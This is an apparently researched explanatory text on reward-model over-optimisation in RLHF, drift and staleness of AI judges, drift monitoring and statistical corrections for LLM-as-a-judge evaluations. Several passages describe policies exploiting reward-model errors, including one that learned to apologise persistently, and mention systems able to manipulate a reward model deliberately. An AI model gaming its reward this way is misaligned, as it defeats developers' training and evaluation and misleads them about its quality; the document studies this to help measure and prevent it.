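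The constant α is how quickly the true score rises at first, and β is how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. Both depend on the reward model and its data. Under the first formula, the true score peaks at d = α ÷ 2β. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the true score peaks with a gain of 1.25 at d = 2.5, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 1,400 answers. Choosing from more answers than that makes the chosen answers worse. Under the second formula, the true score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The two values of d are not comparable, because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further from its start to achieve the same improvement.

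The researchers settled on the best-of-n formula using selections from up to 1,000 answers, and then found that it predicted the results for selections from up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality fell more slowly. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did barely better than chance. Training on the same labels four times left the gold score unchanged, while collecting four times as many labels raised it substantially. A larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence.

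The standard recipe penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, and developers often rely on this KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting point, the policy was no better with the penalty than without it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

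The curves have two larger limits. A gold reward model is also a language model, so it and the small reward models may share errors that a person would catch. The policies of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and the researchers warn that the formulas may not hold for systems that can.

### What later work changed

One possible response was to train the policy directly on the preference pairs, as direct alignment methods do, so that there is no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the results of these methods rise and fall in the same way, and that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fits them well. The study used GPT-4's judgments in place of human ones. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse, which suggests that length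 is only one of many patterns a policy can exploit.

Another approach keeps the old labels but changes how much each one counts. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat over-optimisation as a mismatch between the answers people labelled and the answers the policy now writes. They show that even unlimited labels on the starting policy's answers may not lead to the best policy. A reward model that can't reproduce human judgment exactly will fit rare answers less closely than common ones, and training the policy then makes those rare answers common.

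Their remedy refits the reward model at intervals, giving each labelled pair the weight

(probability of both answers under the current policy) ÷ (probability of both under the starting policy)

If the policy is now three times as likely as before to produce each answer in a pair, the pair gets nine times the weight. This method is closely related to inverse-propensity weighting and needs no new labels. In a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, a gold reward model preferred 62.9% of summaries to the reference with standard training and 73.6% with this weighting.

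The reweighting may account for only part of the method's gain. The method also moves the KL penalty's reference point from the starting policy to a more recent one. In a separate single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%, so the change accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement. The raw weights vary so widely that Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into about 1.014. Like inverse-propensity weighting, the method can't help with answers that nobody labelled.

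The 2022 experiments left open how the amount of labelled data sets the limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. A developer with few labels gains nothing by letting the policy move further, and risks over-optimisation by doing so. To make use of ten times as many labels, the developer should raise the allowance by only about 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten.

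Under this law, labels bring sharply diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) from about 2.5 to 3.6, so 500 times as many labels raise peak quality by about 40%. The researchers tested the law over that range, using labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model to train reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The law explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak quality. A plain logarithm fit almost as well for the smallest reward model, so the diminishing returns are better established than the exact square-root form.

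Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law with human preferences or with full policy training. Their theory also assumes that developers choose the pairs in advance, without learning from earlier labels. The theory therefore gives reason to doubt the value of buying many more labels of the old kind, but it doesn't establish how much people could add by labelling what the policy writes now.

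Over-optimisation still occurs in recent training runs. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy learned to apologise persistently, until training collapsed. The policy's internal activations looked different in over-optimised answers, so the researchers propose a reward model that also reads these activations and adapts as they change. This may make a fixed pattern harder to exploit, but activations alone can't show how much apology people want.

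### Stale answers in asynchronous training

Engineers also use "staleness" for a different problem. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, some machines write answers while others update the policy, so the algorithm may learn from an answer written by a version of the policy that is a few updates old. Engineers call these answers stale rollouts.

Suppose the policy is at step 1,000 and is training on answers generated at step 996, using a reward model trained on human labels of answers from step 0. The system can record which version of the policy generated each answer and with what probability, so it can correct for the four-step lag by reweighting or discarding old answers. Even without that lag, the reward model would misjudge new answers, because its labels would still be for answers from 1,000 steps earlier. Ackermann and colleagues likewise distinguish correcting the policy update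 for a change in the policy from correcting the reward model for it.

### The shelf life of fine-tuned judges

A predictor can also lose accuracy on answers from models that never trained against it. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI judges trained on older models' answers assess newer models' answers. Each judge saw a question with two answers from the same model, one correct and one incorrect, and had to pick the correct one. It got credit only if it picked correctly with the answers shown in both orders, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

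The main experiments used DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems. Singh and colleagues sorted nine answer generators by how often they solved these problems. The weak group, which included Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2-7B, solved 17% to 26% of them, while the strong group, which included Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B, solved 42% to 50%. The strong models were mostly newer, though the two groups' release dates overlap slightly.

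The researchers trained judges from three base models using three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) taught the judge to imitate correct assessments written by GPT-4o. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) taught it to favour a correct assessment over an incorrect one. The third method combined the two. All figures below are changes in percentage points.

| Base model | Recipe | Weak-trained judge, moving from weak to strong answers | Gain on strong answers from retraining on them | Change on weak answers after that retraining | Weak-trained judge, moving from familiar to new questions |
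|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | −4.1 | +0.3 | −1.9 | −2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 | −4.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 | −4.9 |
| Ministral-8B | SFT | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 | −2.1 |
| Ministral-8B | DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 | −4.6 |
| Ministral-8B | Both | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 | −4.7 |
| Mistral-24B | SFT | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 | −4.7 |
| Mistral-24B | DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 | −8.0 |
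| Mistral-24B | Both | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 | −5.5 |

All nine judges scored 0.9 to 6.2 points lower on the strong models' answers. No recipe or base model consistently had the smallest drop, so a developer can't assume that a larger judge will stay accurate longer. Part of the drop probably came from those pairs being harder to judge rather than from staleness, since the base models also scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on the strong models' answers before any training as judges.

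The gain from retraining is cleaner evidence because it compares the old and new judges on the same test. Judges trained on strong answers beat their counterparts trained on weak answers in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The gain was at most 2 points for SFT and at least 4 for the other two recipes.

Retraining did little harm to the judges' performance on older answers. On the weak models' answers, the new judges ranged from 3.3 points worse to 2.1 points better than the ones they replaced. Singh and colleagues conclude that a developer can usually switch to the new judge without much loss.

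They also tried giving the weak-trained DPO judges a further round of training on strong answers, instead of training new judges on those answers from scratch. In the study's accuracy table, the extra round gained 3.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.7 for Mistral-24B and nothing for Ministral-8B, while training from scratch gained 7.0, 4.4 and 4.3 points, respectively. These figures support a weaker conclusion than the study's text, which presents the extra round as nearly matching training from scratch.

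New questions lowered the judges' scores at least as much as new answer generators did. Weak-trained judges scored an average of 4.6 points lower on unfamiliar questions than on questions from their training, with new answers in both cases. Switching from weak to strong answers lowered their scores by an average of 3.6 points. Among strong-trained judges, the largest drop on unfamiliar questions was 10.2 points, and only one judge improved, by 0.6. A developer who updates the answers but keeps the same prompts may therefore miss much of the problem.

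The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, where the researchers tested two of the base models. Judges lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on the strong answers, and retraining gained 1.3 to 4.4 points. How quickly a judge becomes outdated seems to depend on the subject.

These numbers don't transfer directly to reward models in RLHF. The labels are checkable answers, not human preferences, so the study can't show how quickly a model that predicts judgments of taste or tact loses accuracy. The newer generators had also never trained against these judges, whereas a policy in RLHF moves towards whatever its reward model overrates.

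## Changes that only fresh human labels can reveal

A predictor can also lose accuracy while the policy stays the same. For example, a company might run an unchanging customer-service chatbot and have an AI judge score its answers. Customers may start asking about a product that didn't exist when people labelled the judge's examples. People may tire of a cheerful style they used to like. The company's lawyers may forbid promises about delivery dates, which labellers had rated as helpful. The supplier of the judge's underlying model may replace that model without notice with a version that scores more strictly. These are all forms of drift, a change over time in the inputs, the outputs, the judge or what people want.

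*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) distinguishes virtual drift, in which only the incoming cases change; real drift, in which only the correct label for a given case changes; and mixture drift, in which both change. Changed tastes and revised rules are real drift, the one kind that a developer can't detect without labels. An updated judge is none of these, because it changes neither the cases nor their correct labels.

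### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose that in two worlds the chatbot receives the same requests, writes the same answers and gets the same scores from its judge, but in one of them people begin to dislike the cheerful style on 1 July. The worlds differ only in what people would say if someone asked them. Any statistic that a developer computes from the requests, answers and scores therefore has the same value in both worlds, so an alarm that sounds when opinions change would also sound in the world where they didn't.

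The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives an extreme example in which the pictures stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped.

When unhappy users rephrase their requests, complain or leave, a developer may notice that human judgments have changed. These reactions are themselves human feedback, from a self-selected group of users. They are missing during a training run because no users read the answers then.

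*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) states the general result that, without further assumptions, a developer can work out a predictor's accuracy on new cases only if just one rule for the correct labels fits both the old labelled cases and the new unlabelled ones. Usually many different rules fit both sets of cases.

As an illustration, suppose an AI judge flags every answer that gives medical advice. In the old labelled data, half of the answers were bad, and 90% of the bad answers and 30% of the good ones gave medical advice. The judge therefore flagged 60% of answers and was wrong about 20% of them. A month later, 80% of answers give medical advice, and nobody has labelled any of the new ones. Two explanations fit:

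- Users ask more medical questions, and an answer with medical advice is as likely to be bad as before. The judge's error rate has risen to 22.5%.
- Bad answers have become more common, while the shares of bad and good answers that give medical advice have stayed at 90% and 30%. The judge's error rate has fallen to 13.3%.

The unlabelled data would look the same under either explanation, so the developer can't tell from them whether the judge has got better or worse. The developer can get an estimate by assuming one explanation, but the data can't confirm that assumption. Human labels on a random sample of the new answers would show which explanation is right.

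Gradual change is a partial exception. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that a developer can sometimes follow a change without labels by comparing suitable time windows, if the change passes through intermediate stages. It also notes that this method cannot detect a change that leaves the inputs untouched.

### What monitoring without labels catches

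Monitoring without labels is cheap, and it works for changes that show up in the data. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares how cases fall into groups now and at some earlier time:

PSI = sum over groups of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

If refund requests rise from 10% to 30% of all requests, that group contributes 0.22 and the remaining requests contribute 0.05. The total of 0.27 exceeds 0.2, a common alarm threshold.

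*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) tested such measures on 1.37 million Lending Club loans. Artificially altering the borrowers' characteristics raised the index by up to 1.84 for the characteristics and up to 0.92 for the model's scores. Altering only the loans' outcomes changed none of the measures in any period. This result was certain in advance because none of the measures uses outcomes, so it illustrates the argument above without adding evidence for it.

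Developers can also track a predictor's confidence, or how often several predictors disagree. But Solozobov notes that a model's confidence can stay high when it is wrong, and that disagreement doesn't rise when all the models get worse in the same way. AI judges built on similar training data could easily make the same outdated predictions about what people like.

Drift monitors can also raise false alarms. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every drift test was highly significant and none of the changes mattered in practice. In the loan data, ordinary changes over the years pushed the combined warning score to its maximum in later periods, even without artificial damage. Such an alarm is a good reason to collect labels, but neither an alarm nor its absence shows whether the predictor is still accurate.

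### What each use of human labels can show

Developers can use human labels to check a judge in three ways, and each responds to different changes.

| Instrument | What people do | Reveals an updated judge? | Reveals changed standards? | Reveals trouble with new kinds of request? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor set: the current judge re-scores old items whose human labels stay frozen | Label the items once | Yes | No | No |
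| Fresh random sample: people label recent outputs | Label new items in every period | Only as part of the total gap | Only as part of the total gap | Only as part of the total gap |
| Relabelled old items: today's people judge old items again | Repeat earlier labelling | No | Yes | No |

A fresh sample of human labels measures how far the judge's predictions are from people's current judgments, which is what a developer most needs to know. It doesn't explain the gap, but a developer who uses all three instruments can work out how much each cause contributes to it.

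Suppose that in January the judge and the human raters both give answers an average of 7 out of 10. In June, on a random sample of recent answers, the judge gives an average of 7.5 and people give 6.5, a gap of 1 point. The judge now gives the January answers 7.4, and people who relabel them give 6.7. Then

total gap = change in the judge + change in people + effect of new cases

1.0 = 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.3

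The last figure is what remains after subtracting the other two. The judge and people are now 0.7 apart on the old answers, so the remaining 0.3 must come from differences between the old answers and the recent ones. Errors can cancel out in an average, so a developer should also make the comparison separately for each type of request.

### Telling a changed judge from a changed product

Chatbots' judgments of the same items change over time. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had several chatbots score the same items repeatedly in the weeks before the US midterm elections. When Gemini, Sonnet and two settings of Opus rescored presidential actions after 25 days, each one's new scores differed from its old ones by an average of 0.46 to 0.62 points. Their scores differed more, by 0.67 to 0.88 points, from those that other models gave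 on the same day. The changes over time include ordinary randomness between runs, and may also reflect model updates or news the chatbots found on the web.

When an AI judge's scores fall, a team has to work out whether the product got worse or the judge got stricter. If the team gets this wrong, it could withdraw a good product or keep a faulty one. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes running two monitors at once. The main monitor tracks the product. A cheap AI judge scores every output, a stronger judge scores a random 30%, and the monitor raises an alarm if quality seems to have fallen in any topic. The other monitor tracks the stronger judge, using 200 anchor items that people labelled beforehand. After every five outputs, the stronger judge re-scores a random anchor item, and the monitor compares the gap between that score and the human label with the average gap at the start. Changes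 in the product can't affect this comparison because the anchor items stay the same.

The anchor monitor accumulates evidence as a gambler accumulates winnings. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each re-scored anchor that the gap has moved. For the bet that the judge has become stricter,

new stake = old stake × (1 + λ × (starting gap − current gap))

where λ is the size of the bet and the gaps are on a scale from 0 to 1. If every anchor came out 0.05 below the starting gap and λ were 1, the stake would grow by 5% each time. It would pass 100 after 95 anchors, or 475 outputs. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that a stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Li runs ten such bets on one dataset, one for each direction on each of five scoring criteria. An alarm threshold of 100 therefore keeps the total chance of a false alarm to 10%, however long the monitoring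 lasts.

The usual method lacks this protection against false alarms. A team computes the average gap over a rolling window and runs a significance test with a 5% error rate every time a new score arrives. Twenty such tests on separate data would give at least one false alarm 64% of the time. In Li's experiment, the rolling test raised a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the anchor monitor.

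If the anchor alarm sounds, the rule attributes the change to the judge, even if the main alarm sounded up to W outputs earlier. It attributes the change to the product only if the main alarm sounds and the anchor alarm does not sound within the next W outputs. A larger W allows more time to detect a changed judge, but it delays the verdict when the product has changed.

Li tested two real changes to the judge, using 60 simulated streams of 1,200 outputs for each condition, with the change after output 300. In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro and raised scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The monitor correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs, after a median of 498 outputs. With only 50 anchors, and one re-scored every 20 outputs, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs. Li points out that the rule was unlikely to attribute this change to the product,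 because the main alarm responds only to falling scores and this judge raised them.

The harder test kept the same model but gave it a stricter scoring prompt, which lowered most scores by 0.04 to 0.15, enough to make a healthy product look worse. The rule identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs with a window of 300 outputs, and in 91 with a window of 50. In half of the 120 runs, Li had also made the product worse. "Judge" still counts as the right answer in those runs, on the grounds that the main alarm shouldn't be trusted when it relies on a changed judge, but a team that got this answer would still need to find the fault in the product.

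Li repeated the experiments on a set of summaries without retuning anything. The monitor detected the replacement model in 50 of 60 runs. It correctly identified the judge as the cause in every run with the strict prompt, which shifted the summaries' scores further.

The main configuration cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every output, or about 70% with the widest window. On the first dataset, it caught a real decline in the product in 41 of 60 runs. A configuration that cost 21% as much missed most such declines. These costs cover calls to AI models but not the human labels on the anchors, which came from existing datasets.

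The monitor compares the average gap between the judge's scores and the frozen human labels now with the average gap at the start. Each anchor's label stays the same, so the labels cancel out, leaving only the change in the judge's scores. A developer could therefore detect an update by re-scoring items that nobody had labelled. The labels are needed to tell whether the new version is closer to human judgment or further from it.

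Even then, the judge's scores are compared with the labels people originally gave the anchors. If people now prefer shorter answers, an unchanged judge still scores the anchors as before, so the alarm doesn't go off. If a developer updates the judge to match the new preference, the alarm goes off even though the judge has improved. Li acknowledges this limit and recommends having people relabel the anchors periodically.

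### Netflix's weekly comparison with human raters

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Netflix that relies on fresh labels. A language model writes short explanations of why a member might like a title, for example because it resembles something the member has watched. During the tests, the model produced hundreds of thousands of different explanations a week. AI judges reject any explanation that fails one or more of three essential criteria, and the model gets up to three chances to revise it.

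Each week, Netflix has people label about 300 explanations. The sample includes explanations that the judges passed immediately, passed after revision or permanently rejected, with extra weight on newer titles. Including rejections lets Netflix find good explanations that the judges rejected by mistake. Because the sampling is uneven, the raw results don't represent explanations overall unless they are reweighted.

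At least three people rate each explanation, and the majority decides the correct label. Kong and colleagues then score the judge and each individual rater against the majority. The judge passes if

judge's score ≥ average rater's score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

Suppose three raters catch 90%, 85% and 80% of the explanations that the majority calls bad. Their average is 85% and the standard deviation is 5 points, so the judge must catch at least 75%. If the raters catch 95%, 80% and 65%, the average is 80%, the standard deviation is 15 points, and the judge has to catch only 50%.

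Kong and colleagues chose a moving threshold so that a difficult week wouldn't count against the judge. But vague guidelines also make raters disagree, which lowers the standard for the judge just when the guidelines need attention. And a standard deviation from as few as three raters is a rough estimate.

During a five-week test with tens of millions of members, the judge stayed within the limit on every measure, including on new titles, so the system never triggered re-tuning. That is good evidence that the judge remained about as reliable as a human rater during the test. But the automatic response to drift is still untested in live use, and Kong and colleagues say they can't tell how the system would handle changes over a year or more.

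The people who read the samples also found problems that the agreement scores did not reveal. Some explanations met every essential criterion but were still confusing. Others compared two stand-up specials that shared descriptive tags but came from very different cultural settings. When such a problem recurs, Netflix's experts revise the guidelines for the raters and re-tune the judges to match. Agreement scores are a poor way to find such problems because raters and judges who follow the same flawed guideline tend to agree. Revising the guidelines is also a case of drift, since labels people gave under the old ones may now be wrong.

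### A sudden change in the requests

The cases given to Netflix's judge never changed sharply, but Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) created such a change in *PromptOps*. They took 600 German and English online-shopping conversations that people had rated from 1 to 5 and built streams of 500 in which the mix of high-rated and low-rated conversations changed abruptly after the 214th. The judge's underlying model stayed the same, while an automatic process periodically rewrote the judge's instructions to fit the latest human ratings.

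In one kind of stream, a typical judge built on a small GPT model had an average error of 0.38 points just before the change, less than half the error of a judge using the original instructions. Just after the change, its error was 0.67 points, about 8% higher than with the original instructions. Two more rounds of tuning on fresh ratings reduced the error to 0.48 points, about 32% lower than with the original instructions. All twelve tuning set-ups lost some of their advantage after the change and regained at least part of it by the end, but most did not return to their earlier level.

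The initial loss suggests that tuning had fitted the judge to the old mix of conversations, although Kleinkop and colleagues did not establish this as the cause. The recovery was probably better than it would be in a real service, because the experiment supplied a human rating immediately after every conversation.

### Voters who became harder to please

Human standards can change quickly even when the answers don't. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and choose one, call a tie or say that both are bad. The researchers kept only pairs of models whose versions never changed, which left about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024.

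For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose for all 14 pairs that received at least 50 votes in both an early and a late period, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Harder questions don't seem to explain the rise, which was still 1.57 points a month after adjusting for the language, subject, difficulty and length of the prompts, and 1.30 points a month on easy prompts in English.

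A change in who votes might also have explained the rise, so Chen and colleagues tracked individual voters by network address. Among voters active for at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month. Voters who arrived later were also stricter from the start. The share among first recorded votes rose by 1.25 points with each later month of arrival.

Voters' choices between the two answers changed much less. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share was flat during 2024, after falling in 2023, when there were few votes. Chen and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model. A voter who sees answers of quality a and b, and accepts only answers of at least quality r, votes "both are bad" when

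max(a, b) < r

Raising r makes this outcome more common, but it doesn't change which answer is better. Most reward models learn from choices between two answers, so a rise in r mostly wouldn't show up in their training data or their scores. By contrast, an AI judge trained on pass-or-fail labels from 2023 will tend to pass answers that people would have rejected in 2024.

The same data show how unchanged models can help separate a change in people's standards from a change in a product. Seventeen of the eighteen unchanged models with enough votes showed a significant rise in "both are bad" votes, and a company that tracked only one of them could have concluded that its model had got worse. Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly change in standards from votes on other unchanged models and subtracted it, which reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. This method resembles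 relabelling old items, but the models answered new prompts each time, so relabelling saved pairs of prompts and answers would be a stricter test.

The votes can't show why people became stricter. Voters may have demanded more, or they may have become better at noticing flaws. The models on the site also improved at an almost steady rate, so the data can't separate the effect of seeing better models from the effect of anything else that grew over the same months. Chatbot Arena's voters chose to take part, so other people's standards may change faster or slower.

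### A change of mind or a slip

When a person relabels an old item differently, their standard may have changed or they may just be inconsistent. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how often people reverse themselves on a moral question. They asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 such choices, six of which appeared twice in every session. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over a period of up to two weeks.

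On average, participants gave a different answer to the same question about 6% to 20% of the time, and they did so more often on questions with harder trade-offs. The researchers also trained models to predict each participant's choices. The models' error rate was up to 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent participants than for the most consistent ones. In three out of four tests, the error rate also rose as participants answered more questions after the models were trained.

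A developer who relabels old items therefore needs to know how often people change their labels when nothing else has changed. If raters change 12% of their labels an hour later, a 15% rate of change after a year is weak evidence of a new standard. The direction of the changes can help, because a stricter standard mostly turns passes into fails, while random slips go both ways in roughly equal numbers.

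Even when people's judgments change systematically, it's still unclear which ones a developer should follow. Some participants in the kidney study relied on fewer patient characteristics in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants may have worked out what mattered most to them, which would make their later answers better guides, or they may have been tired, which would make the earlier answers better. The choices alone don't show which explanation is right, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

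### Giving old labels less weight

If standards have really changed, a developer can train mainly on recent labels. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt direct preference optimisation, a direct alignment method. They start from the Bradley–Terry formula and let the score of an answer depend on the date. Training then multiplies the penalty for each comparison by

γ^(age of the label)

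where γ is a number between 0 and 1, and the newest labels have age 0. With γ at 0.95, a label 50 time steps old counts for about 8% of a new one. A simpler alternative is a sliding window, which gives full weight to labels up to a certain age and discards the rest.

Son and colleagues tested the method on artificial drift. In one experiment, one reward model chose the preferred answers early in a dataset and a different one chose them later. When nearly all preferences reversed late in the dataset, discounting predicted the new preferences up to 20% more accurately than standard training. When 70% or fewer of the preferences differed, the two methods did about equally well, and discounting did no harm when nothing changed. In another experiment, opinions moved gradually from those of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil, and discounting raised accuracy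 from about 55% to over 60%.

These results show that discounting can help when most preferences reverse, which is a far larger change than the one on Chatbot Arena. In one set of experiments, the researchers chose γ using the true date of the change, which a developer would rarely know. The method also needs some labels from after the change. If every label predates the change, discounting only gives more weight to the newest ones.

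Keswani and colleagues note that reweighting suits real changes in preference, while random inconsistency requires methods that tolerate noisy labels. If people's standards haven't changed, discounting old labels loses information without any benefit. The loss is greatest for rare failures. With γ at 0.95, a label on a dangerous answer from 99 steps ago counts for about 0.6% as much as a new label, although people are unlikely to have changed their minds about it. A developer can have people relabel a sample of old items to find out which kinds of judgment have changed, and then discount only the old labels of those kinds.

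## How many human labels a trustworthy measurement needs

Suppose an AI judge passes 80% of a chatbot's answers, and the developer wants to know what share people would pass. A few hundred human labels can correct the judge's scores on all the other answers, because they show how often the judge is wrong and in which direction.

### Correcting a pass/fail judge

Two numbers describe the judge's errors. Its sensitivity is the share of good answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails, where "good" means that people would pass the answer. The judge passes most of the good answers and some of the bad ones, so

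observed pass rate = sensitivity × true pass rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true pass rate)

Solving for the true pass rate gives

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. With an observed rate of 80%, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the true pass rate is 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 83%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 833 would then be good and 167 bad. The judge would pass about 750 of the good ones and 50 of the bad ones, which matches the observed 80%.

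In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use the same error rates to show that the judge's raw score is too high when the true pass rate is below 75% and too low when it is above. A judge with these error rates also makes improvements look smaller than they are. If a model's true pass rate rises from 50% to 90%, its raw score rises only from 60% to 84%.

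### When the error rates are out of date

Now suppose the developer measured the judge's specificity in January, and the chatbot has since learned to write bad answers that look good. The specificity has fallen to 0.5, but the judge still passes 80% of answers. The true pass rate is now 0.3 ÷ 0.4, or 75%, while the old calibration gives 83%. Bad answers have risen from 167 to 250 in every 1,000, but the developer's figures haven't changed. The developer could detect this with human labels on current answers, but not with an anchor set.

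Error rates can also differ between sets of cases at the same moment. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), two AI judges looked for images with wrong labels in part of ImageNet-Hard, an image-recognition benchmark. When their results were corrected with error rates from other image sets, the estimated share of wrong labels ranged from 42% to 87%, depending on the set. With error rates measured against human labels, it was 48%. The judges found about two thirds of the wrong labels that a human annotator found there, but almost none of those in another set, ImageNet-A. A judge's sensitivity therefore depends on what it is judging, and a developer can't safely use a figure measured on another task.

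### When the judge makes the estimate worse

The correction removes bias but adds uncertainty, because the developer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the human labels. Suppose people label 200 random answers in the 83% example, and the judge scores an unlimited number. The corrected pass rate then has a 95% margin of error of about 7.7 percentage points, calculated with the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use. If the developer ignored the judge and reported the pass rate among the 200 labelled answers, the margin would be about 5.2 points.

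The judge makes the estimate worse here because the correction uses the human labels only to measure the judge's errors. It ignores the share of labelled answers that people passed, which is itself a good estimate. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity to improve on human labels alone, both must exceed about 85%, even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are good. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, and none met their condition for beating human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another set of chat comparisons.

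Specificity is especially hard to measure when failures are rare, because a random sample contains few bad answers. Lee and colleagues suggest a small pilot, for example with ten good and ten bad answers, to decide how many more of each kind to label. The extra bad answers have to resemble those that occur in use, so a developer can't label only the ones the judge flagged.

### Prediction-powered inference

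A different method, prediction-powered inference, uses both the judge's scores and the human scores directly:

estimate = average judge score on all answers + average of (human score − judge score) on labelled answers

If an AI judge gives 100,000 answers an average score of 7.5 out of 10, and people score a random 500 of them an average of 0.4 points lower than the judge does, the estimated average human score is 7.5 − 0.4 = 7.1. This estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, because if the judge overrates answers, the amount subtracted rises, on average, by as much as the judge's score does.

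With plenty of judge scores, the remaining uncertainty comes from how much the gap between human and judge varies from answer to answer. A judge that follows people closely leaves small, steady gaps. With a poor judge the gaps can vary more than the human scores do, and the estimate is then worse than human labels alone. The usual remedy is to add a weight, λ:

estimate = average human score on labelled answers + λ × (average judge score on all answers − average judge score on labelled answers)

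Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the basic method. The best value is the covariance of the human and judge scores divided by the variance of the judge's scores. This removes the part of the variation in human scores that the judge's scores can predict, so the variance becomes

variance with human labels alone × (1 − correlation²)

The labels can therefore give as precise an estimate as up to 1 ÷ (1 − correlation²) times as many. At a correlation of 0.7, the factor is 1.96, so 500 labels are equivalent to about 980. They are equivalent to about 670 at a correlation of 0.5 and about 2,630 at 0.9.

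In the 83% example, the judge's correlation with people works out at 0.56, so 200 labels do the work of about 290.

| Method, with 200 random labels | Margin of error | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±5.2 points | The labelled answers are a random sample of the answers being measured |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | ±7.7 points | The judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on labelled and unlabelled answers |
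| Prediction-powered inference with the best λ | ±4.3 points | The labelled answers are a random sample of the answers being measured |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, even the basic prediction-powered estimate has a lower variance than the sensitivity and specificity correction if the labelled and unlabelled answers come from the same distribution. Lee and colleagues prefer the correction because the distributions often differ. Suppose half of the current answers are good, but only 25% of the developer's labelled answers are, because that set was collected to study failures. With the judge above, the basic prediction-powered estimate would be 40%, while the correction would still average 50%. Prediction-powered inference is therefore the better choice for a developer with a fresh audit sample. The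 correction suits an older or deliberately unbalanced set of labels, but only if the judge's error rates still hold.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, under certain assumptions, an LLM judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed, however many answers it scores. The theorem covers pass/fail scores, human labels on a random sample, and estimates that are right on average and use only the judge's scores and the human labels. It assumes that the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the judged model's answers are good. The squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels is then at most 0.5, which limits the saving to half.

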